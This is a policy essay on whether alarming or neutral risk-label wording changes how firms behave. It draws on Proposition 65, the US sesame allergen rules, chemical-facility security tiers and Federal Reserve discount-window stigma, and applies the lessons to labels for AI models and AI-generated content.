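California's Proposition 65 uses far more alarming words than Chile's law. Voters passed it in 1986 after a series of scandals over toxic contamination. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to significant amounts of chemicals "known to the State of California to cause cancer" or reproductive harm. The list of chemicals had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*.

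The threshold for a warning is low. A business must warn about a carcinogen if the exposure would cause more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. The word "known" also covers many chemicals that scientists have shown to be harmful only in animals. Private citizens can sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 per violation, so a business that is unsure about its exposures has a reason to put up a sign.

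As a result, warnings appeared in shops, parking garages and apartment buildings, and for decades the standard text did not name the chemical. In 2018, a proposed cancer warning for coffee drew so much ridicule that the state later exempted coffee. Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them* repeats a common complaint that the law leaves Californians "over-warned" and "under-informed". If customers see the same frightening sentence everywhere, they cannot use it to choose between products. Under the simple version of the argument for alarming wording, firms should then lose their reason to avoid the warning.

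Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, reply to critics that the law was meant mainly to get businesses to redesign their products before any customer saw a warning. It can therefore succeed even if the warnings are useless to shoppers, as long as companies hate printing them. They also observe that warnings appear on only a small fraction of the goods in a store. They quote a former enforcer of the law who thinks people ignore a general sign on an office building but pay attention when a label says that children's jewelry contains lead.

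They call their article, a defense of the law, "intentionally lopsided", and Polsky once brought cases under the law for the state. Their examples also show how hard it is to credit the wording for changes in products. Many of these changes, such as less lead in brass faucets and hair dye, followed lawsuits, and private parties had sent more than 22,000 notices threatening to sue by 2017. A firm that removes a chemical may fear the word "cancer", a lawsuit, or both.

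### Did firms remove the chemicals?

Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, a nonprofit that studies toxic chemicals, and the University of California, Berkeley, conducted 32 interviews with people at large manufacturers and retailers. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78% of interviewees said Proposition 65 had led businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 63% said it had also changed products they sold outside California. Jennifer Ohayon, who led the study, said the biggest reason was that companies didn't want to label a product as containing a chemical that causes cancer.

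The 32 interviews are the most direct evidence that a label's wording matters to firms, but the sample is small, and interviewees may misremember their employers' motives or make them sound better than they were. Interviewees also mentioned the risk of lawsuits, so their answers do not separate the label's effect from that of the penalties behind it.

Food Packaging Forum, an organization that follows research on chemicals in packaging, reports that 41% of those interviewed chose to eliminate listed chemicals instead of reducing them to the level at which no warning is needed. One reason was that firms found it unclear how the legal exposure levels translated into concentrations in a product. Chilean firms knew the exact threshold and stopped just short of it, while some companies selling in California went further to be safe because they didn't know where the threshold was. An unclear threshold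 makes bunching just below it harder, though it also has drawbacks, including needless warnings and lawsuits.

If companies removed the chemicals, people's bodies should contain less of them. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with blood and urine samples that the US government collected between 1999 and 2016. It covered 37 chemicals, 26 of them on the California list, but only 11 of those had data from both before and after listing.

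Levels generally fell nationwide, whether or not a chemical was on the list. Listing may have contributed, since companies often change their products nationwide, but federal rules and consumer campaigns may have too. Nationwide product changes also make it hard to measure the law's effect by comparing Californians with other Americans. Californians did have lower levels of 18 of the chemicals, though the state's strict emissions rules are a likely reason for the lower levels of those linked to diesel exhaust. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* (2024) nevertheless concludes without qualification that the law works, which is more than the data can support. Settlements of Proposition 65 cases partly funded the study.

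An older comparison gives the law better support. Polsky and Schwarzman describe an analysis of industrial emissions between 1986 and 1996, the law's first decade. Releases of listed chemicals fell considerably more in California than in the country as a whole, while releases of unlisted chemicals did not. This largely rules out a general decline in pollution as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from fear of the warning and how much from fear of a lawsuit. David Roe, who published the analysis, was the main author of Proposition 65.

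Some of the clearest changes in chemical levels in people's bodies were substitutions. Levels of BPA, a hormone-disrupting chemical used in plastics and can linings, fell by 15% after California listed it in 2013. Levels of BPS, a close relative that was not on the list, rose by 20%. After the state listed a plastic softener called DEHP in 2003, DEHP levels fell and levels of the related DiNP rose. DiNP levels then fell after the state listed it in 2013. These patterns suggest that listing changes what manufacturers use, but that the replacement may be no safer. While sweeteners at least differ chemically from sugar, BPS was a concern because it resembles BPA.

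### What would have to be true of AI

An alarming label can push AI developers toward safer models only if someone outside the company can measure the danger. Chilean food makers print the sugar content on the package, and anyone who doubts it can send the food to a laboratory. A cereal company therefore can't avoid the warning label by not measuring its sugar. An AI developer that runs its own tests may be able to avoid a warning by not looking hard for the danger. If a weak test costs less than a safer model, a more damaging label gives the developer more reason to choose the weak test.

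Buyers also have to react to the label, and cereal buyers reacted lastingly only to bad news. If customers already know that a model is powerful, labeling it as powerful may have as little effect as putting a warning on a cereal that everyone knew was fattening. Some customers might even take a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity as a recommendation, since the ability to find flaws in software is useful for defending it.

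A deeper difference between food and AI is who gets hurt. People who eat a sugary cereal bear most of the harm themselves, so information about it gives them a reason to choose another. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the model's customers lose nothing. Barahona and colleagues found that labels are poorly suited to harms that buyers don't bear, and that taxes handle them better. Even without such harms, the best sugar tax in their economic model reduced sugar intake by 31% more than the best label did, though at a higher cost to shoppers. For AI, the pressure might have to come more from investors, insurers, staff or large customers worried about liability than from ordinary users.

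Finally, the developer has to be able to remove the danger without making the product much worse. Some dangerous abilities may be as easy to remove as the sugar in yogurt. A company might leave certain material on pathogens out of the training data and lose little that most customers want. Skill at breaking into computers may be harder to remove, like the sugar in cookies, because it draws on the same understanding of code that customers pay for. Where removal would ruin the product, the developer can only add safeguards. An alarming label encourages that only if safeguards earn a milder label, and they don't under a capability label such as "Critical".

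## The case that duties matter more than words

One position is that firms respond mainly to the duties attached to a risk label. A company reads a rule to find out what it will have to do and what that will cost, so two labels that require the same tests, safeguards and filings should get much the same response even if their names differ. The cases for neutral and for alarming wording both assume instead that a frightening name makes a large difference, though they disagree about what it leads firms to do.

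Labels can carry stigma even if duties matter more. A label may get most of its reputation from the duties attached to it, because outsiders learn what a name means by seeing what happens to the products that carry it. If a regulator renamed "Critical" models "Tier 3" and kept every safeguard, customers might soon treat the new name like the old one. Firms can also budget for duties more easily than for stigma, so duties may weigh more in their planning.

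In the worked example, the developer began to report once the chance of being caught reached 28%. Switching to the neutral word lowered that threshold to 22%. Keeping the harsh word but dropping the duties would have lowered it to 8%.

A real test needs a case where the label and the duties give a firm conflicting incentives, or where a label the public can't see brings duties. American rules on sesame created the first situation, and a security program for chemical plants came close to the second.

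### Why bakers added sesame

On January 1, 2023, sesame became the ninth "major food allergen" in US law, alongside milk, peanuts, wheat and others. More than 1.6 million Americans are allergic to it, some of them severely. According to the Food and Drug Administration's *The FASTER Act*, companies already had to list sesame as an ingredient, with a few exceptions. The new law made them declare it as an allergen too.

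The change also gave makers of foods with no sesame in the recipe a duty to keep stray sesame out, for example by cleaning shared equipment between batches. This is hard in a bakery. The head of the American Bakers Association told Congress that the seeds are small and light and get into hard-to-reach places, according to Michigan Public (2023). A food safety consultant compared the new duty to asking bakers "to go to the beach and remove all the sand". The association's head also said that FDA typically expected a recall if a product contained traces of an allergen, even when the package had a "may contain" warning.

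Some bakers found it cheaper to comply by adding sesame to the recipe. Once sesame is a declared ingredient, a stray seed no longer counts as contamination. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that had campaigned for sesame labeling since 2014, describes this in *Have a food allergy?* as a quick way to avoid both cleaning and the risk of a recall.

CSPI counted at least five companies and brands that publicly admitted adding sesame after the law passed: Chick-fil-A, Olive Garden, Culver's, Dave's Killer Bread and Pan-O-Gold, a bakery that supplies schools. *New label law has unintended effect*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, adds Wendy's and United States Bakery, bringing the total to at least seven. The true number is probably higher, since CSPI also found many products that had begun to declare sesame without explaining why publicly.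 InsideHook's *Sesame Is Now a Major Food Allergen* repeats a Washington Post list of 18 brands and stores, though some of the brands have the same owner.

The companies were fairly open about their reasons. Olive Garden said it was adding "a minimal amount of sesame flour" to its breadsticks because of possible cross-contamination at the bakery. Pan-O-Gold told a schoolgirl's mother that its equipment was not set up for the cleaning the law would require.

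These firms all told customers exactly what was in the bread, but the bread became more dangerous for people with the allergy. CSPI points out that even a trace can set off a reaction and that people don't always reread the label on a product they have eaten for years.

### What the regulator could stop

FDA said in December 2022 that it "does not support" adding sesame for this purpose, but that the practice was legal. When CSPI petitioned for a ban, FDA refused, saying it could stop companies from falsely declaring an ingredient but not from adding one (Henderson 2024, *Bimbo Bakeries Defends Practice of Intentionally Adding, Falsely Listing Sesame as Ingredient*). In September 2023 the agency publicly criticized the trend and issued new guidance on preventing cross-contact.

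In June 2024, FDA sent a warning letter, *Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc* (2024), objecting to four Sara Lee breads whose labels declared sesame although the recipes contained none, and to a fifth bread whose label did the same with walnuts, almonds and hazelnuts. FDA told Bimbo that labeling was no substitute for keeping allergens out. The rule therefore allowed a company to add sesame on purpose and declare it, but not to declare sesame that wasn't there, even though the bread without sesame would be safer to eat.

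Bimbo replied that it had been unable to control traces of sesame in some factories. It had decided that the safest course for allergic customers was to add sesame to everything baked on the same lines as products containing it. Its Phoenix factory used no sesame on the bread line, but it made the same four breads as other factories, and Bimbo wanted one label for each bread nationwide. The company said it would not change its sesame labels, according to ABC News' *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back*.

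Bimbo's defense is stronger than it first sounds. If a bakery can't keep sesame out, an allergic customer is better off with a definite warning than with a loaf that is usually safe. But the defense holds only if adequate cleaning is impossible, not just expensive, and it doesn't help customers who lose a bread they used to be able to eat.

### Where sesame has gone since

Some of the best-known sesame additions have been reversed. Olive Garden changed suppliers, and its breadsticks have been sesame-free since October 2023, according to The Takeout's *Did Olive Garden Really Change Its Iconic Breadsticks?* In-N-Out said in June 2024 that its buns in Texas and Colorado contained sesame flour. In September 2026 it confirmed removing the flour from its buns in ten states, as FOX LA's *In-N-Out Burger reveals updates to its recipe ingredients* reports. It presented the change as one of several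 quality improvements and has not confirmed that allergies were the reason.

Other companies still sell buns that contain sesame. Chick-fil-A still listed it in its white buns in September 2026, according to Tasting Table's *In-N-Out Is Making A Rare Change To Its Iconic Burgers*. In February 2026, Wendy's told the advocacy group Food Allergy Research & Education (FARE) that its premium bun now contained sesame, according to FARE's *Ingredient Notice (Milk, Sesame, Wheat)* (2026). The FDA still warns shoppers that foods they normally buy may now contain sesame.

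Adding an allergen also makes customers' safety depend on the label being right. In October 2026 the grocery chain WinCo recalled hoagie rolls sold in seven states because United States Bakery had discovered that the packaging did not list sesame flour, according to *WinCo Foods Recalls Hoagie Rolls Over Undeclared Sesame* (2026). Nobody had reported an illness. In 2022 the same bakery had told customers it would add a little sesame flour to all its hamburger and hot dog buns and rolls, although the recall notice does not connect the recall to that change.

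### How much the sesame case proves

The duty to clean and the "contains sesame" warning gave bakeries opposing incentives, which rarely happens. A bakery that wanted to avoid the warning more than the cleaning would have cleaned. Several large companies chose the warning instead, which is the reverse of reclassification gaming, and at least one printed it on bread that didn't need it.

But "contains sesame" is not a very frightening label. About one American in 200 has the allergy. If all of them stopped buying a brand of bun, and three relatives of each did the same, the brand would lose around 2% of its customers. Other customers have little reason to care about the label. The case shows that a costly duty can outweigh a mild stigma, but not that a company would accept a cancer warning to avoid cleaning its equipment.

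Companies also responded differently to the same duty. According to InsideHook, Jimmy John's took sesame out of its wheat bread to make its whole menu sesame-free, while McDonald's arranged with its suppliers to have both seeded and plain buns. They probably differed because keeping sesame out costs some companies much less than others. Olive Garden, for example, could do it by finding another bakery, without cleaning anything itself. This fits the argument from duties, but the reversals suggest that customers also had some influence, since a restaurant chain that had already escaped the cleaning duty had no legal reason to go back.

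### A label that the public seldom saw

In 2006 Congress authorized the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The resulting program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, ran from 2007 until its legal authority lapsed in July 2023. Besides chemical manufacturers, it covered many other sites that held dangerous chemicals, such as universities, warehouses and food factories.

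DHS published a list of 322 chemicals with a threshold quantity for each. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which burns, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which someone could steal for use as a weapon. Any facility at or above a threshold had to complete an online form called a Top-Screen, giving its location, chemicals and the amounts. DHS used the answers to estimate the harm from an attack that released the chemicals on site, from a theft, or from sabotage of a shipment. It rated about 80% of facilities as not high-risk, and those had no duties beyond reporting.

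DHS provisionally placed the remaining facilities in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. They then had to assess their own weak points, and DHS used this assessment to confirm the tier or remove the label. Facilities that kept the label had to write a security plan covering up to 18 standards, such as fencing, access control and cybersecurity, and submit to inspections. The standards were stricter for the more dangerous tiers. A facility that defied an order to comply could be fined up to $25,000 a day or shut down.

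A facility could leave the high-risk category by changing what it held. CISA, the DHS agency that later ran the program, said facilities typically lost the label because they had removed the chemical, reduced the amount, switched to a weaker concentration, or been sold or closed. The number of high-risk facilities fell by about half in the program's first eight years.

| Date | Facilities rated high-risk |
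|---|---|
| Start of the program | about 7,000 (preliminary ratings) |
| April 2014 | about 4,200 |
| December 2014 | about 3,600 |
| February 2018 | 3,500 |
| November 2020 | 3,281 |

The first three figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, a 2015 report for members of Congress. DHS attributed most of the early drop to facilities' own decisions. It said more than 3,000 had voluntarily removed, reduced or modified their chemicals and were no longer high-risk.

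Public stigma is an unlikely explanation, because the ratings were largely confidential. The program's rules restricted access to facilities' submissions and to the risk ratings DHS based on them. A public list of the most dangerous plants could have helped attackers choose targets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). Their areas contained 373 high-risk facilities, but 13 of the committees had no access to the program's data in the system DHS had built for sharing it. If the people planning for a chemical leak couldn't look up a plant's rating, its customers probably couldn't either.

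The duties are therefore the likelier cause. A company that could get rid of a security plan, inspections and background checks by emptying one tank had a good reason to empty it, whether DHS called the site "high-risk" or "Category B".

### Other reasons for the fall

The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the facilities may have closed. Others may have lost the label when DHS reviewed their assessments and decided its preliminary rating had been too high. The program also had no comparison group, so it is impossible to know how many facilities would have cut their stocks anyway to save money or prevent accidents.

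Secrecy doesn't completely rule out an effect of the word, either. It makes stigma among customers much easier to rule out than fear inside the company. Managers knew the rating, and a government letter warning that terrorists might use their plant to kill people nearby could have alarmed them more than a letter about "Category B". Some employees would have known too, since the program required background checks.

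The timing complicates a simple explanation based on duties. By February 2015, when most of the fall had already happened, DHS had approved security plans for only about 43% of the regulated facilities. It didn't begin checking whether facilities had carried out their plans until September 2013. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) reports that, in the first 69 completed inspections, 34 facilities had missed at least one deadline in their plans. DHS had chosen to work with these facilities instead of penalizing them. So the companies that removed chemicals early were mostly reacting to duties they expected or to the paperwork, not to inspections.

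It is also unclear how much safer the country became. Removing a chemical reduces the danger at that site, but switching to a weaker concentration may only bring the plant below a numerical threshold. GAO found in 2018 that DHS was not measuring how much its inspections reduced the plants' vulnerability. The lapse in 2023 might have been a test, since facilities that had removed chemicals only to avoid the duties would have been free to bring them back. But the duty to report lapsed too, so DHS lost its means of finding out whether they did.

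### Mistakes in what facilities reported

The ratings depended on what facilities reported. For poisonous gases, one of the most important figures was the "Distance of Concern", which is how far from the plant a toxic cloud could seriously injure or kill people after a short exposure. DHS used it to estimate how many people an attack would kill. Each facility calculated the distance itself with an online tool, and DHS checked the answer only if it had already rated the facility high-risk. A facility that understated its distance enough to avoid the high-risk label therefore also avoided the check.

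For its 2015 report, GAO recalculated the distance for a random sample of facilities. It estimated that at least 2,700 facilities had misreported it, or 44% of those with a chemical that could cause a toxic release, and that at least 1,200 of these had given a distance that was too short. These figures are the low ends of GAO's statistical ranges, and its central estimates were 4,173 facilities with a wrong distance, including 2,384 that gave one that was too short. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was at least 2.4, so the area in danger was about seven times as large as reported.

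Far fewer facilities had the wrong risk rating, because the distance was only one of several inputs. DHS reran the ratings for GAO's sample and found one facility that it might have misclassified. From that case, GAO estimated that 85 high-risk facilities nationwide could have the wrong rating, with a range from 2 to 543. GAO had no access to the DHS rating tool, so it couldn't check DHS's result.

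The audit does not show that companies misreported distances on purpose. Many of the wrong distances were too long, which would have made a plant look more dangerous. The instructions were also confusing. The online tool belonged to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which let companies reduce the distance to account for walls and drains that would contain an accidental spill. DHS did not allow this, because its scenario was a deliberate attack. A company that reused its EPA figure would have understated its distance unintentionally. GAO noted in 2018 that DHS had since begun to verify the data that facilities reported.

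Some facilities hadn't reported at all. In 2013 DHS compared its records with the Environmental Protection Agency's and wrote to about 3,300 facilities that seemed to be missing. Of these, 1,056 had to file a Top-Screen. By April 2015 DHS had rated only 24 of those 1,056 high-risk and was still reviewing 44. Many had probably never heard of the rule. Even so, a confidential label can't be relied on to bring in complete reports, because it removes the public stigma without removing the duties or telling firms that they exist.

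### Can words and duties be separated?

The main objection to the argument from duties is that lawmakers seldom choose a label and the duties attached to it independently. The 2006 law told DHS to regulate only facilities that "present high levels of security risk". That phrase described the danger and also justified background checks and the power to shut a plant down. Congress would have had trouble passing the same duties for facilities of "moderate concern". If so, the label does affect firms, because it helps determine their duties. If a regulator starts with a mild label, industry may use it to argue for mild rules.

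Sesame shows another way a name can bring duties with it. Congress added sesame to the legal category of "major food allergen" without writing a cleaning rule for bakeries, and duties that already applied to milk and peanuts then applied to a small, light seed that is unusually hard to remove from an oven. Classifying coal ash as non-hazardous had the opposite effect and took away much of the Environmental Protection Agency's power to enforce the rules. Under the EU AI Act, developers can avoid most of the duties for high-risk systems only by avoiding the "high-risk" classification, so even a firm that doesn't care about the name has a reason to contest it.

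The name of a risk label matters even if duties matter more, because the name changes a firm's behavior by changing its obligations. A regulator that wants to predict how firms will respond should look at those obligations. A company that writes its own safety policy can attach any duties to any word, as OpenAI did when it gave "High" lighter duties for self-improvement than for cybersecurity. A legislature has less freedom, because existing statutes affect what the word means, and courts and later legislators will read their own meaning into it.

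Duties also don't explain every effect of a label. Chile's labeled cereals all faced the same restrictions, but only those whose calories had surprised shoppers lost sales permanently. The argument that duties matter more is strongest where outsiders already know about the danger, don't care about it or can't see the label. An AI company may have more to fear from its customers than from the regulator if those customers learn something new from a label.

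## Does a milder name bring in more reports?

People who favor neutral names expect firms to report more readily if a regulator softens a frightening label. If duties matter more than wording, a new name alone should change little. The longest-running evidence comes from banking, where the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), has tried for decades to make its emergency loans less embarrassing.

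The Fed makes these loans through its "discount window". Borrowing there works like a report, because it reveals to the Fed that the bank is short of cash. A bank can avoid revealing this by borrowing elsewhere, sometimes at a higher rate. The extra interest shows how much the bank will pay to avoid the stigma, which is hard to measure for food labels or chemical plants.

### How borrowing came to signal weakness

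Banks borrowed heavily from the discount window in the years after the Fed was founded in 1913, apparently without embarrassment, according to *History of Discount Window Stigma* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. In the late 1920s the Fed began to discourage this borrowing because it feared that habitual borrowers would become weak. But it generally charged less than the market rate, so it had to limit demand in other ways. From 1973, a bank had to show that it had tried private lenders first. Anyone who learned that a bank was using the window could therefore conclude that it had run out of other options.

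This rule also helped outsiders work out which banks were borrowing. *Stigma and the discount window* (Carlson and Rose, 2017) points out that a bank had to reveal its need to the market before it could go to the Fed. The Fed also published its total lending in each of its 12 districts, so when lending jumped in a district with few large banks, traders had only a few banks to suspect.

The turning point came on May 11, 1984, when Continental Illinois, one of the largest banks to become insolvent, borrowed $3.6 billion from the discount window. The loan became public, which gave sound banks more reason to fear that borrowing would make them look insolvent too. The loan was officially "adjustment credit", which sounds like routine bookkeeping. The dull name did not protect later borrowers from suspicion, because people had learned that a bank taking such a loan might be insolvent.

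Carlson and Rose explain that this kind of stigma can reinforce itself. If sound banks avoid borrowing, most of the remaining borrowers are in trouble, and outsiders are then right to be suspicious. But banks borrowed freely after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the blackout of August 2003, when everyone knew that the cause lay outside the banks.

### The 2003 reform

In January 2003 the Fed replaced adjustment credit with "primary credit" for sound banks and "secondary credit" for weaker ones. It changed the lending terms at the same time.

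| | Adjustment credit | Primary credit | Secondary credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Sound and weaker banks | Generally sound banks | Banks that don't qualify for primary credit |
| Interest rate | Below the Fed's target for the market rate | At first, 1 percentage point above the target | Higher than for primary credit |
| Questions | Bank had to show a real need and that it had tried other lenders | None about need or other lenders | Closer oversight and limits on how the bank uses the money |

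*Provision of Liquidity through the Primary Credit Facility during the Financial Crisis* (Artuç and Demiralp, 2010) estimated how much the reform reduced banks' reluctance to use the window. In the model, a bank that is short of cash compares the market rate with the cost of using the window, which is the Fed's rate plus a hidden fixed cost. If the hidden cost is high, banks keep bidding for market loans on days when cash is scarce, so the market rate jumps and the window is little used. With a low hidden cost, they turn to the window as soon as market loans become expensive.

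The two economists estimated the hidden cost by matching the model's interest rates and borrowing as closely as possible to the real ones from June 1998 to March 2007. The cost fell by almost 90% after the reform, from 0.054 to 0.007 in the model's units.

This is good evidence that the reform worked in ordinary times. But the estimate leaves out the days when rates rose furthest above the Fed's target, which is when reluctance would be easiest to see. The data also end a few months before the financial crisis began in August 2007.

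### Calling it "a sign of strength"

Early in the financial crisis, the Fed tried to reduce the stigma of borrowing from its discount window. It halved the extra interest on primary credit, and on August 17, 2007, its officials told large banks that it would regard borrowing as "a sign of strength". *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* (Hu and Zhang, 2023) reports that Citi, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wachovia then each borrowed $500 million and announced it, but made clear that they did not need the money. JPMorgan and Wachovia returned most of theirs the next day. Thirty days later, borrowing from the window was back down to $207 million.

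Having two names also caused trouble. On October 24, the New York Fed lent $400 million as secondary credit, the kind for weaker banks. The next day, at least one bank paid almost 10 percentage points more for a market loan than the Fed charged for primary credit. Artuç and Demiralp quote a market newsletter, which explained that traders who heard a sound bank had borrowed from the Fed that day might mistake it for the weak bank that had borrowed the day before.

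The label "secondary" had become dangerous for a bank because of the rule about who could borrow under it, not because the word itself is alarming. The milder label "primary" gave sound banks little protection as long as outsiders couldn't tell which kind of loan a bank had taken.

### How auction bids revealed the stigma

In December 2007 the Fed opened a second source of loans, the Term Auction Facility, designed to avoid the window's stigma. Every two weeks, banks bid for a fixed amount of money by naming an interest rate. The highest bidders won, and they all paid the same rate, that of the lowest winning bid. The same banks could borrow from either the auction or the window, against the same collateral (assets pledged as security) and for the same length of time.

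In *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) treated auction bids above the discount window's rate as a sign of stigma. Suppose the window charges 2.5% and a bank bids 3% in the auction. If the auction rate is 2.4%, the bank would also have won with a bid of 2.5%. If the auction rate is 2.8%, the bank pays 2.8% for money it could have borrowed from the window at 2.5%. Bidding above the window's rate therefore never saves the bank money and sometimes costs more, so it makes sense only if the bank wants to avoid the window.

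Banks bid above the window's rate in 56% of 1,540 cases across 21 auctions between December 2007 and September 2008. Occasional mistakes can't explain this, since half of the banks that ever bid above that rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. Banks also couldn't safely assume that the auction rate would be low, because after mid-March most of these auctions settled above the window's rate.

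Those bids averaged 44 basis points (0.44 percentage points) above the window's rate, or about $34,000 on a 28-day loan of $100 million. Winners paid the auction rate rather than their own bids, so not every bank paid this much. But Armantier and colleagues measured the rates at which banks actually borrowed in two private markets and found similar gaps of 42 and 46 basis points. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the gap rose to 143 basis points in the auction and 117 in each private market, an average of 126 across the three.

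These figures are minimums, since a bank might have been willing to pay more. They also date from about five years after the Fed introduced the name "primary credit" and reserved it for sound banks.

The auction lent far more than the window. It had a new name, but it also differed in ways that could have reduced stigma under any name. Banks bid at the same time, and the money arrived three days after the auction. Hu and Zhang argue that this delay kept out the weakest banks, which needed cash immediately and went to the window. Winning at the auction was therefore a weaker sign of trouble than borrowing from the window.

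### The fear outlasted the crisis

*Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) uses records of individual overnight loans between banks from 2014 to 2024. It found little stigma before the pandemic, except during two days of market trouble in September 2019. Stigma returned in March 2020, although the Fed had made borrowing from the discount window cheaper and the eight largest US banks had announced that they were borrowing from it to "break the stigma". On March 20, three days after that announcement, domestic banks took 83% of their overnight loans at rates above the window's. The extra interest that month was small, averaging about 6 basis points.

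Stigma faded later in 2020 but came back in 2022. Over the next two years, 54% of the banks that took overnight loans from other banks paid more than the window's rate at least once. Unlike the Fed's loans, these need no collateral, which might partly explain why banks paid more. But during the bank failures of spring 2023, banks that overpaid had already placed enough collateral with the Fed to get, on average, 76% of what they borrowed from the window instead.

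The banks' fear may have been unfounded. *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending* (Beyhaghi and Gerlach, 2023) examined all 42,726 primary credit loans from 2003 to 2019. Borrowers' share prices did not fall after the loans, and during the financial crisis they rose by about 1% over three days.

Government examiners didn't seem to punish banks for borrowing either. Some state-chartered banks alternate between Fed and state examiners, and only the Fed has full access to the window's records. If examiners held borrowing against a bank, Fed examiners should have downgraded borrowers more often than state examiners did, but they didn't.

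Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that stigma persists because the Fed keeps discount window loans confidential. Since 2010 the Fed has had to name borrowers, but only after about two years. The secrecy protects borrowers, but it also means that a bank considering a loan can't see who else is borrowing or that nothing bad happens to them.

It is less clear whether borrowing from the window is a bad sign. Beyhaghi and Gerlach found that borrowers defaulted about three times as often as other banks with similar published figures. In the newer New York Fed data, 0.4% of borrowers failed, compared with 0.7% of all banks and 2.4% of those that had overpaid to avoid the window. The two studies cover different years, and the New York Fed comparison does not adjust for differences between banks. Even so, in recent years, overpaying to avoid the window was a worse sign than borrowing from it.

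### When borrowers' names leaked

In 1932, borrowing from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a new US government lender, became stigmatized even though the agency's name had not changed. At first, its loans were confidential and similar to those banks could get from the discount window. On August 22, the clerk of the House of Representatives unexpectedly began publishing partial lists of the agency's borrowers, while the discount window's borrowers stayed secret.

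*Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) compares banks in one Fed district before and after the leak. Banks that switched to the window kept about the same share of their assets in safe forms such as government bonds, while that share fell by 9 percentage points among banks that continued to borrow from the agency. *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019) reports that only weaker banks used the exposed lender, while the confidential one attracted stronger banks.

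Banks had good reason to avoid being named. In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), Anbil found that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. The effect on the banks named first faded after later lists named others. The Depression was an extreme time for a bank to be named in the newspaper, but the leak shows that exposure alone can drive the stronger firms away.

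### What the reform can show about the name

The Fed had good reason to change the price of its loans and its questions to borrowers together in 2003. While the loans were cheap, it had to question borrowers to stop banks from borrowing from the window and lending the money on at a profit. Charging more removed the profit and the need for most of the questions. The Fed introduced the new names as part of the same reform.

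Artuç and Demiralp's model accounts for the Fed's interest rate separately from the hidden cost. But it can't determine how much of the fall in the hidden cost came from the new name, the end of the questions or the new rule that only sound banks qualified. The economists credit the Fed's easier procedures. Dropping the questions also removed a real burden, so part of the fall wasn't a reduction in stigma.

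The rest of the evidence suggests that the name did little by itself. "Adjustment credit" was already a dull name when Continental Illinois borrowed under it, and banks still avoided the window in 2007, when the loans were called "primary credit". But nobody knows how banks would have behaved in the crisis under the old name. Artuç and Demiralp's simulations suggest that market rates would have spiked much higher without the reform, though that result again reflects the whole package of changes.

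### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Labels on AI-generated images and text allow cleaner tests, because a platform or researcher can change the wording and little else. In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labeling such posts "Made with AI". Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted, reports that even minor edits could trigger the label, which surprised many creators. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* gives the example of people who had used an AI tool to extend a photo's background, and reports that users saw the label as a punishment. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers content made or edited with AI.

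The creators complained about accuracy as well as tone. A photographer who had extended a background could reasonably object to a label implying that AI had made the picture. "AI info" avoids that mistake by being vaguer, so viewers learn less from the label itself.

The change also provides little evidence about whether creators had been hiding their use of AI to avoid the old label. An editing tool could trigger the label without any declaration from the creator, and the complaints show only that people disliked the old wording.

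### How the wording affects audiences

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabeled or with one of several labels, and later rated how much they believed its claims. In the first of two experiments, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" was statistically significant, but the one between "False" and "AI-Generated" was not.

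These labels differed in more than tone. The "False" label, for instance, mentioned independent fact-checkers. Some of the words also mean different things to people. MIT Sloan describes a study in which people associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content whether or not AI had made it, but took "AI generated" to describe how the content was made. A creator who accepts "AI-generated" but rejects "manipulated" may therefore be denying that the content is misleading, rather than avoiding a harsher word for the same fact.

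The second experiment separated the description from the warning. Some labels only described the image as "edited or digitally altered" or "generated using artificial intelligence", some only warned that it "could mislead people", and some did both. On average, mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations, about as much as the warning, which lowered it by 0.14. A label with both lowered it by 0.34.

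In both experiments, though, labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. A creator who mainly wants attention may lose almost nothing from the neutral label.

All the images in these experiments were misleading, so people were right to believe them less. But labels can also hurt honest creators. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that people rated labeled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. Readers assumed that AI had done all the work, the same assumption that Meta's users feared people would make.

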